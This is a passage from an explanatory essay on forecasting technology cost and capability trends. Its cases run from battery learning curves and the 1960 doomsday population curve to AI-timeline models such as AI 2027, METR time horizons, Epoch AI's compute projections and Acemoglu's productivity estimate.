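*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that the price of battery packs falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, that production grows by 60% a year, and that the two trends together point to a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. If production grew by 60% every year until then, the price would fall below $1, so the $27 forecast must assume much slower growth later on. The forecast depends more on when growth slows than on how well the curve fits past data.

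For a young technology, forecasters also have to decide whose production counts. In *The structure of technological learning*, Atouife and Jenkins (2026) examined electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. The two main designs use different materials and supply chains, so producing one may not make the other cheaper, and Chinese and Western manufacturers may not learn from each other. Atouife and Jenkins found that plausible assumptions about this shared learning led to widely different cost forecasts. The error formula doesn't account for these differences because it assumes that the forecaster has chosen the right series.

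### Trend models against expert estimates

Planners often ask experts for cost forecasts, particularly where data are scarce. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared structured surveys of experts with four trend models, some based on time and some on production, for six technologies. These were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (CORDIS, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). They made forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019.

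The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. In forecasts for 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Similarly, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts are often seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes falling outside their ranges.

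But experts and models both overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy and market forces caused a structural change across the energy sector. Because a single change could have affected several of the technologies at once, the five misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than five independent misses would be. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that the forecasts extended at most ten years ahead. The researchers also caution against concluding that models usually beat experts.

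Other evidence from clean energy supports this. A large collection of expert forecasts predicted that battery packs would reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* reports that they reached that price in 2024. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found that wind-power experts surveyed in 2020 expected 2050 costs to be half what experts had expected in a 2015 survey.

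Large computer models of the economy and climate also underestimated how fast solar power costs would fall. Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of work by Way, Ives and colleagues, reports that such models projected that solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, but they fell by about 15% a year. Modellers had also set minimum costs, and actual prices repeatedly dropped below them. Some floor must exist, as with the fabricator's motors and metal, but the modellers had set it too high.

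Forecasters should not always expect faster progress than experts do. Batteries, wind and solar are famous because their costs fell so far, and experts on nuclear power overestimated progress. A safer lesson is that experts should give wider ranges and start from the measured trend where there is one.

Experts may be more useful when forecasters ask them about something other than cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then use technologies with known records to convert these ratings into a likely cost reduction per doubling of production. In a check on three technologies, including solar panels and onshore wind, the projected cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. The method offers a way to estimate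 a trend for a technology too new to have one, but the check has the same selection problem as Farmer and Lafond's because all three technologies succeeded.

### Adding more data about the market

If a trend alone leaves wide errors, a natural response is to add more information. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this on electronic components in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (October 2026). They used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to follow 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they tracked the frontier, roughly the level reached by the best 1% of products so far, and tried to forecast whether it would advance by more than about 26% between one observation and the next.

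M'Hamdi and Jeong tested one model that used four facts about the frontier's past, such as its recent growth and the time since its last advance, and a larger model that added 20 market indicators, including competition between manufacturers and changes across the wider range of products. For each of 19 test years, they fitted both models only to data from earlier years. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a capability that advanced than to one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

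The extra indicators lowered this score by 0.042 on average and made it worse in 15 of the 19 years. They also made the larger model overconfident. Its forecasts between 20% and 30% averaged 24%, but advances followed only 10.7% of them. A more flexible type of model also did worse with the extra indicators.

Market information may still be useful. The catalogues lack sales volumes and buyers' needs, which may matter more than what is on offer. In the earliest test years, the model also had as few as 55 past cases from which to estimate the weights of 24 indicators, and weights based on so few cases easily reflect coincidences. The smaller model did only about as well as always predicting 11%, the overall frequency of advances. The average squared gap between its probabilities and the outcomes was 0.098.

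M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that progress came in jumps. In 29 capabilities they studied closely, 78% of the episodes of rapid advance lasted a single year. Over three-year periods that began with an advance, the first jump accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain. Their frontier exaggerates this pattern somewhat, since it can only stay still or rise. Farmer and Lafond also found little sign of fat tails in their cost data.

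Even so, jumps make it hard to estimate volatility from a short record. Five years without a jump produce a small K and a narrow range, and the next jump may fall far outside it. A longer record is more likely to contain a jump, but it still gives little guidance on changes larger than any in the data. Statisticians have separate extreme-value methods for those.

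## Choosing the curve and how far to extend it

Farmer and Lafond's error formula assumes that a technology keeps improving at the same average rate, so its trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But improvement can accelerate, or slow as the technology nears a ceiling, and for years the data may not show which is happening.

Suppose the statistics office also counts the household fabricators in use, and finds 100,000 in 2021 and 150,000 in 2026. Petra fits an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage every year, in this case about 8.4%. Hugh expects the growth rate to rise with the number in use, because fabricators can print parts for more fabricators. He fits a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Their colleague Ines thinks only 300,000 households will ever want a fabricator, so she fits an S-curve with that ceiling.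 The table gives the three curves in thousands of fabricators.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2023 | 119 | 118 | 115 |
| 2026 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2031 | 200 | 225 | 300 |
| 2035 | 233 | 311 | 1,500 |
| 2036 | 240 | 338 | infinite |

Between 2021 and 2026 the curves never differ by more than 4%, so a count with an error of 5% can't be used to tell which is right, but by 2035 the highest forecast is more than six times the lowest. Hugh's formula divides 1,500 by the number of years left until 2036, so in 2036 it divides by zero. Ines chose the S-curve's ceiling herself, though a ceiling of 600,000 would fit the counts almost as well.

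### The population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve like Hugh's to the human population. They used 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and arrived at

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. It becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

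The researchers had a causal argument for this shape. Most animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might control its surroundings better and grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the curve must reach infinity at a finite date.

The evidence was impressive by ordinary standards. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The researchers also ran a kind of hindcast, calculating that the data available in Napoleon's time would have put the date within 30 years of theirs. They gave their date a margin of 5.5 years and noted that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond the period their data covered.

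According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster used the equation as an attention-getting illustration and did not really expect an infinite population. The researchers wanted governments to cut the birth rate by about half. Umpleby's list of the exchanges that followed includes a 1962 article in which they distinguished "projections" from "forecasts". In the usual sense of these words, a projection is the result if a pattern continues, and a forecast includes the claim that it will continue.

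For more than thirty years, the population kept up with the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was ahead in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that it fell behind around 2000. The equation gives about 6.9 billion people for the start of 2000 and 27 billion for the start of 2020, but the real figures were about 6.1 and 7.8 billion. When the date passed last month, a little over 8 billion people were alive.

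The main reason was that parents in one country after another chose to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas the equation implied nearly 4% by 2000. *End of the world in 2026?* criticises the equation for leaving out finite resources. That is a fair criticism of any curve that reaches infinity, but birth rates fell without the world running out of food.

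The total population was slow to show the change because it had run ahead of the curve. Umpleby's list includes a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", but the growth rate had by then been falling for about two decades. A forecaster can therefore get earlier warning of a break by watching the growth rate as well as the total.

The 5.5-year margin was also misleading because it accounted for scatter around one curve but not for model error, the possibility that the curve itself was wrong. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the equation and reports that an exponent of 1.17 with a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

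### Henry Adams and the square root of history

The Henry Adams forecast that Fisher and Severini cite rests on much less data. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams (1909) divided history into phases and supposed that each lasted the square root of the one before. He gave the "mechanical" phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The "electric" phase would then last about 17 and a half years, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four more, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted another century, thought would reach that limit in about 2025, the date Fisher and Severini cite. Adams thought the difference between the two dates negligible.

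The rule's result also depends on the unit of time. If Adams had counted the 300 years as 3,600 months, the square root would have been 60 months, or five years, and the electric phase would have ended in 1905, before he wrote the essay. Adams had essentially one number, which he had chosen himself, to constrain his curve, while von Foerster and his colleagues had 24 estimates.

### S-curves drawn too early

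Assuming an S-curve every time can also lead to bad forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that nothing can grow forever but lists cases where forecasters expected a trend to level off too soon. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten out, but they went on falling. The World Energy Outlook kept forecasting that solar power's growth would level off, and it didn't. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons and forecast a slowdown, but the next AI model released landed above their curve.

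Knowing what causes a limit is more useful than studying the shape of the data. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease sets a limit that researchers can estimate in advance. Astral Codex Ten's other example is the air-speed record, which rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. An engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay to develop a faster one.

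### As far forward as the trend reaches back

A forecaster who can't identify the right curve can at least limit how far to extend it. In a post from June 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, proposed extending a trend as far forward as it reaches back, so ten years of data would support a forecast ten years ahead.

The random-walk formula gives this rule some support, because unforeseeable shocks and a misjudged trend contribute equally to the error when a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Shocks cause most of the error in shorter forecasts, but the error from misjudging the trend grows faster with distance, and at twice the length of the record it contributes twice as much as the shocks.

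This doesn't prove the rule, because the total error grows smoothly through the point where its two parts are equal. The rule also doesn't keep the error to any fixed size. For a technology with a volatility of 0.15, the typical error at the limit is a factor of 2.1 with ten yearly changes and 3.3 with thirty. Only some decisions can tolerate an error that large. Above all, the formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes, so it leaves out structural breaks.

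Astral Codex Ten presents an argument known as Lindy's law, which does allow for breaks in a trend. Someone who comes across a trend at a random moment in its life, and knows nothing else about it, is as likely to be in its first half as in its second, so there is an even chance that the trend will last at least as long again. More generally, a trend that has lasted m years has an m/(m + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The essay dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it has lasted seven years, and the formula gives it a 22% chance of breaking within the next two.

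On this reasoning, Kokotajlo's rule is rather permissive. A trend extended to the rule's limit has an even chance of breaking before it gets there. Assuming that the forecaster sees the trend at a random moment may also be too generous, because people tend to notice a trend once it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life.

How far the rule allows a forecast to extend also depends on when the trend began. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, so the rule would allow a forecast for 2033. But they have grown faster since 2024, and a forecaster who treats that as a new trend should stop at about 2028. The population curve of 1960 is a more serious counterexample. Its data went back 1,958 years, so the rule would have allowed a forecast for the year 3916, but the curve failed after about forty years.

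*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the more cautious claim that a line steady for many years often continues for "at least another year or two". This is probably safer, but it is of little use to someone planning for 2040.

Instead of setting a fixed cut-off, forecasters can treat the date when the trend ends as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* assumed that the fast growth in computing power would fall back to a slower rate between 8 and 18 years ahead. It then projected when training runs would pass the median of one set of estimates of the computing power needed for transformative AI. Leaving aside improvements in algorithms, the central estimate was August 2046, with a 95% range from June 2039 to July 2060. The 8-to-18-year range is a judgment, but readers can see it and replace it with their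 own.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. An accompanying statistical model used two methods to forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

One method, time-horizon extension, extrapolated from METR's data to estimate when AI's 80% time horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Of the forecasters, Eli Lifland put the required horizon at ten years of human work, while Nikola Jurkovic put it at six weeks. The model then moved the date earlier, on the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

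The other method, benchmarks-and-gaps, started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks. It then extended time horizons to a lower threshold and added the forecasters' estimates of how long developers would need to close the remaining gaps in ability, such as handling large and complex codebases.

The forecasters gave a weight of 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. These times form a geometric series, whose sum is

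4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years. The first ten take 29 months and raise the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about six weeks of work. The next ten take ten months and raise it to about 130 years of work. All the rest take another five and a half months.

### The objections

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this date does not depend on how capable AI is today. A curve that started at a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes would still reach infinity after 45 months. Only the first doubling time and the 10% reduction matter, yet the original model treated the 10% as known exactly.

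titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. They fitted about equally well. But one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date. With different assumptions about which data points to trust, titotal drew six curves, whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

titotal also objected to the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Run backwards, they implied that AI tools had made research slower in 2022 than it would have been without any AI. The forecasters believed the tools had made it slightly faster.

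The S-curve for RE-Bench had the same weakness as Ines's. The forecasters guessed that scores would level off at 2.0, above the 1.5 they took as the best human performance. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have matched the best humans. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve had already almost levelled off, which titotal did not believe either. The forecasters entered their own estimates of the date into the simulations rather than using this curve directly.

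### The reply

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Correcting a bug in the speed-up calculation moved the median date nine months later. Under Lifland's estimates, all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic together moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

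They rejected the nanosecond objection. They argued that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so a forecaster who starts from a lower time horizon should also start with a longer doubling time. This is reasonable, since nobody would expect a system with a one-nanosecond horizon to improve on the same schedule. But the result then depends on how quickly the doublings get shorter, which can hardly be estimated from the data.

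The forecasters also defended superexponential growth, and said they should have given it more weight. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI system that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such a system, the time horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

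They also argued that planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes are skills people use over and over again in long projects, so an AI system that learns them well enough for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project.

The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential. Time horizons could grow exponentially for many years and speed up only near the end. The forecasters concede that this is conceivable but think it unlikely. The argument about skills bears more directly on timing, but it relies on intuition. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be before working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling would take 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%.

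A small change in this number changes the date a lot. The table shows the same calculation for a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3.75 years |
| 0.92 | 4.7 years |
| 0.95 | 7.5 years |
| 0.98 | almost 19 years |
| 1.00 | never |

These cases are hard to distinguish using early data. The first three doublings take 12.2 months at a ratio of 0.90 and 12.8 months at 0.95. In a note published by METR, one of the time-horizon study's main authors makes the same complaint about the AI Futures Project's later model, in which changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is a system so useful that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

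The forecasters defended their model by arguing that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is plausible if readers see how much the forecast changes with the inputs. The median of August 2027 looks much less precise once readers know that the same method gave November 2029 after corrections.

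### Which curve the later data favour

METR's results since then are evidence against some of titotal's six curves. The two steepest put the 80% time horizon at six weeks by mid-2026. In November 2026 the best systems had a time horizon of about a working week on METR's usual 50% measure, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was too slow. If it had continued from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, horizons would have reached only about ten hours by November 2026. A doubling every four months gives about 31 hours, much closer to a working week. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but it favours a faster exponential over both the old trend and the steepest superexponential curves. A mild acceleration would fit as well.

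The newest points most influence whether a curve appears to bend, and are also the hardest to measure. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier. Taken literally, that is a doubling time of two months. But the low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, which would make it no better than GPT-5.2.

The choice of curve can also depend on which AI systems the data include. METR spent from August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it concluded that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the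 public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The data show acceleration when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so a forecaster without access to those models could reasonably have chosen the wrong curve.

The AI Futures Project has reduced its reliance on time horizons. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because both had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons currently take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In a later update, the project said that extrapolating time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs or how far growth will accelerate.

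The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that the current uplift is 2 and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. He assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the current uplift is only 1.2, it takes about 33 months. These estimates are much less sensitive to their inputs than those from the superexponential curve.

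The inputs are less certain, however. Kokotajlo relied partly on surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up. Infobae reports that METR considered similar polls at the company very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The AI Futures Project found it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had produced the three dates.

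### Looking for reasons a trend will bend

A forecaster can also ask what a trend needs in order to continue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, does this for the computing power used to train the largest AI models. That power had grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, and at the same pace the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. Epoch AI first assumed that recent growth would continue, then looked for anything that might stop it before 2030.

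| Input | Recent or expected growth | What might stop it | Why Epoch AI expects growth to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | AI companies' revenue triples each year | The largest computing clusters would cost about $200 billion each | Revenue would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 |
| Data | Training datasets grow 2.7 times a year | High-quality human text becomes scarce | Developers can use images, video and text that AI systems generate |
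| Chips | Installed capacity grows 2.3 times a year | Supply grows more slowly than training runs | One large training run uses only about 2.5% of capacity |
| Power | Demand from the largest AI systems grows 2.1 times a year | A training run needs gigawatts, close to the average demand of a large city | Developers can spread the work over several sites |

For chips, such a check gives an approximate date for a bend that no curve fitted to past training runs would have revealed. If training runs grow by 4 to 5 times a year and chip capacity by 2.3 times, the share of capacity used by one run roughly doubles each year. Starting from 2.5% in 2025, it would reach 100% between 2030 and 2032. Companies would run short of chips for their customers before then, so either chip production speeds up or the growth of training runs slows, probably soon after Epoch AI's projection ends.

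Epoch AI considers three kinds of departure from the trend most credible. Investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly, shortages of chips or power could hold back construction, and AI could speed up progress by taking over a substantial part of AI research.

Figures from 2026 suggest that some trends have grown faster than this baseline. Epoch AI put growth in AI companies' revenue at threefold a year, while the AI Futures Project reported in its first update of 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. One company's growth can come partly at its rivals' expense, so this doesn't show that the whole industry grew as fast. The tenfold growth also has to slow soon, because continuing it from $10 billion in early 2026 would bring Anthropic's revenue to $100 trillion in early 2030, roughly the output of the entire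 world economy. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown and uses fivefold to sevenfold annual growth in its model.

METR's findings at Anthropic matter more for the shape of the curve. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Epoch AI had named this kind of departure as a possible reason for faster progress. If METR is right, a forecast could predict computing power accurately and still underestimate what AI can do. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI support that concern.

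Epoch AI acknowledged that its method can extrapolate only abilities that have already started to improve, so the method gives a minimum. Epoch AI gave autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task on which AI had shown little progress. About a year later, AI systems were producing major proofs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams lists.

METR also looked for obstacles that might slow Anthropic down. Infobae reports that METR found no major ones in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. But METR's view of these obstacles had changed several times during the investigation, and it said it had no confidence in this conclusion.

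## Reasoning from causes when there is no trend

Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks forecasts limited to abilities that are already improving miss most of what will matter beyond the next few years. In March 2025 he proposed working out how hard a task is and what a machine would need to do it, even if no machine has come close.

### The case against starting from present abilities

Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks that AI systems cannot yet perform, and these tasks have no useful trend to extrapolate. Current systems do very badly at robotics, for example, and a straight line through a few scores near zero would put success decades or even centuries away. Without a trend, forecasters tend to imagine a cheaper, better version of today's AI. If all this is true, their forecasts leave out most of the value and are too low.

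He accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. Forecasts for 2025 fit this division. According to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, forecasters were mostly right about that year's benchmark scores but had mixed results on real-world effects.

Erdil gives three examples of forecasters falling back on present abilities. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write rules covering every contingency. Within a decade, systems that learn from examples were doing many tasks for which nobody could write such rules. Later in the 2010s, the book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap, which fit the systems of the time but not the ones that soon began to write and draw. In the third example, from 2016, the computer scientist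 Andrew Ng published a table of AI's abilities that left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important nine years later.

These examples show that people misjudge which tasks AI will learn next, but they are weaker evidence that forecasts are too low overall. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, and that estimate was not too low. Erdil also lists no failed forecasts that started from first principles, so the comparison is one-sided. His main example of the method is Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware and forecast human-level AI for 2029. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their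 answers and concluded that human-level AI would take a century or more. As of late 2026, Kurzweil's forecast looks much better than Hanson's, though 2029 is still three years away.

One of Erdil's own predictions has also done well. Eloundou and colleagues' widely used study of which jobs language models might affect had concluded that tasks needing scientific skills would resist automation. Erdil expected the opposite because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Evolution refined sight and movement over a very long time but not scientific reasoning, so people are probably inefficient at science and easier for machines to overtake. AI systems have since proved major theorems.

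But people who extended trends also foresaw this. In a 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI thought AI would probably solve a famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, and Edelman said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within five years would not be a great surprise.

### Acemoglu's estimate of under 1%

Erdil mainly criticises a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the gain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

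For the share of tasks, he takes from Eloundou and colleagues the figure that language models could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. A study of computer vision suggests that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of such tasks, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. On the saving, trials of AI tools suggest that they cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14%, or 15% in Erdil's rounder version. The whole calculation is

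0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.66% over ten years

The figure has varied slightly between versions. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes an early draft that gave at most 0.71%, and argued that even this might be too high because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn. The effect on GDP is somewhat larger, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

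Erdil objects to the 20% because it describes what language models could do in about 2023. It is as if Petra had estimated the fabricator's effect on shops in 2036 by listing the objects it can print in 2026. The practice is common. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

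However, Acemoglu's forecast still falls short of a transformation if only that number is raised. The table repeats his calculation assuming that AI can do every task. It also gives the inputs of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares with Acemoglu's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Acemoglu, if AI could do every task | Aghion and Bunel |
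|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy that AI could affect | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

To get a much larger effect, a forecaster has to raise the adoption and savings figures as well. There is reason to raise them, because they too describe early tools. A system that did a whole job unaided would save far more than 27% of the labour cost, and more firms would find it worth buying. If AI could do every task, firms adopted it for half of them and it saved 80% of the labour cost, the same formula would give a productivity gain of about 21% over ten years. That would roughly double US productivity growth, which has averaged 2% a year since 1947. The formula is meant for small changes, so a result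 this large is only a rough guide.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises the formula itself, arguing that the paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones before the calculation starts. This is a fair complaint about the paper's scope, since a share of existing tasks can't, for instance, include products that nobody makes yet.

### Acemoglu's defence and the data so far

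Acemoglu stood by the forecast in a 2026 essay. According to Inc. Russia, he explained that the 20% covers the simple office and cognitive work that AI should be able to automate by the late 2020s. By that explanation, the figure includes some progress in AI, but none in the last years of the forecast. He expects firms to automate only about a quarter of that work within ten years because earlier technologies spread slowly. For example, New York and London had central power stations in 1881, but only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s.

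He concedes that AI models have improved faster than he expected, but says the forecast is holding up so far because few applications are ready for firms to adopt easily. He also calls his figure of 5% of work "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

Slow adoption is a better answer to Erdil than the one in the original paper, because it could keep the effect small over ten years even if AI learned many new tasks. It is less convincing over longer periods. The comparison with electricity is also an extrapolation. Factories had to rebuild around electric motors, whereas Sevilla and Edelman point out that ordinary people already have ChatGPT on their phones and that AI can help firms install AI.

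Growth data do not yet show which forecast is right. Business Today reports Acemoglu's view that AI has not shown up in productivity statistics and that most firms using it see no real gains. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed. These observations count against predictions of a boom by now, but they are weak evidence about the ten-year forecasts. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to 0.07 percentage points a year and Aghion and Bunel's to 0.68, and productivity growth often varies from year to year by more than either amount for other reasons. Erdil's argument is about tasks that AI could not do in 2025, so even if he is right, those tasks would have added little to output so far.

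### From the brain to a probability

For tasks without a trend, Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows the tasks are possible and gives a rough idea of what they require. He puts the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has performed about 10^24 operations. The largest AI training runs passed that figure around 2023. Developers can also afford to run a system at the brain's speed, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime.

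On this view, they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and it must be compact, because the genome that carries it would fit in 100 megabytes. Developers might find another by trying designs, which takes computing power. Erdil argues that the search should need at most 10^45 operations, since thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done. The search should also need more operations than developers have already used, which he puts between 10^26 and 10^30.

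He has no good way to narrow this range, so he spreads the probability evenly over its orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Each tenfold increase in the total effort then has the same chance of success. There are 15 orders of magnitude between 10^30 and 10^45. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of them, and the chance that they find the algorithm by then is

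3 / 15 = 20%

Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers could make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the system.

The next table shows how the 20% changes with the two ends of the range.

| Most operations the search could need | 10^26 spent so far | 10^28 spent so far | 10^30 spent so far |
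|---|---|---|---|
| 10^35 | 33% | 43% | 60% |
| 10^41 | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| 10^45 (Erdil's limit) | 16% | 18% | 20% |
| 10^55 | 10% | 11% | 12% |

Erdil's 20% comes from the high end of his starting range. The low end gives 16%, a small difference for such a crude method. The upper limit affects the result more, which is awkward because a physicist who found a looser limit on evolution would lower the probability without learning anything about AI research.

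The assumption that the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude affects the forecast more than either end of the range does. If the range runs from 10^30 to 10^45 operations, but the probability is highest at the low end and falls steadily to zero at the top, the chance of success by 2030 is 36%. A forecaster might prefer this shape because researchers can reason about designs, while evolution searched blindly. If the probability instead rises steadily from zero at the low end, the chance is 4%. A forecaster who thinks evolution's long search was mostly necessary might prefer that shape. Spreading the probability evenly over the number of operations, instead of over orders of magnitude, would put almost all of it near 10^45 and leave a chance of about one in a trillion.

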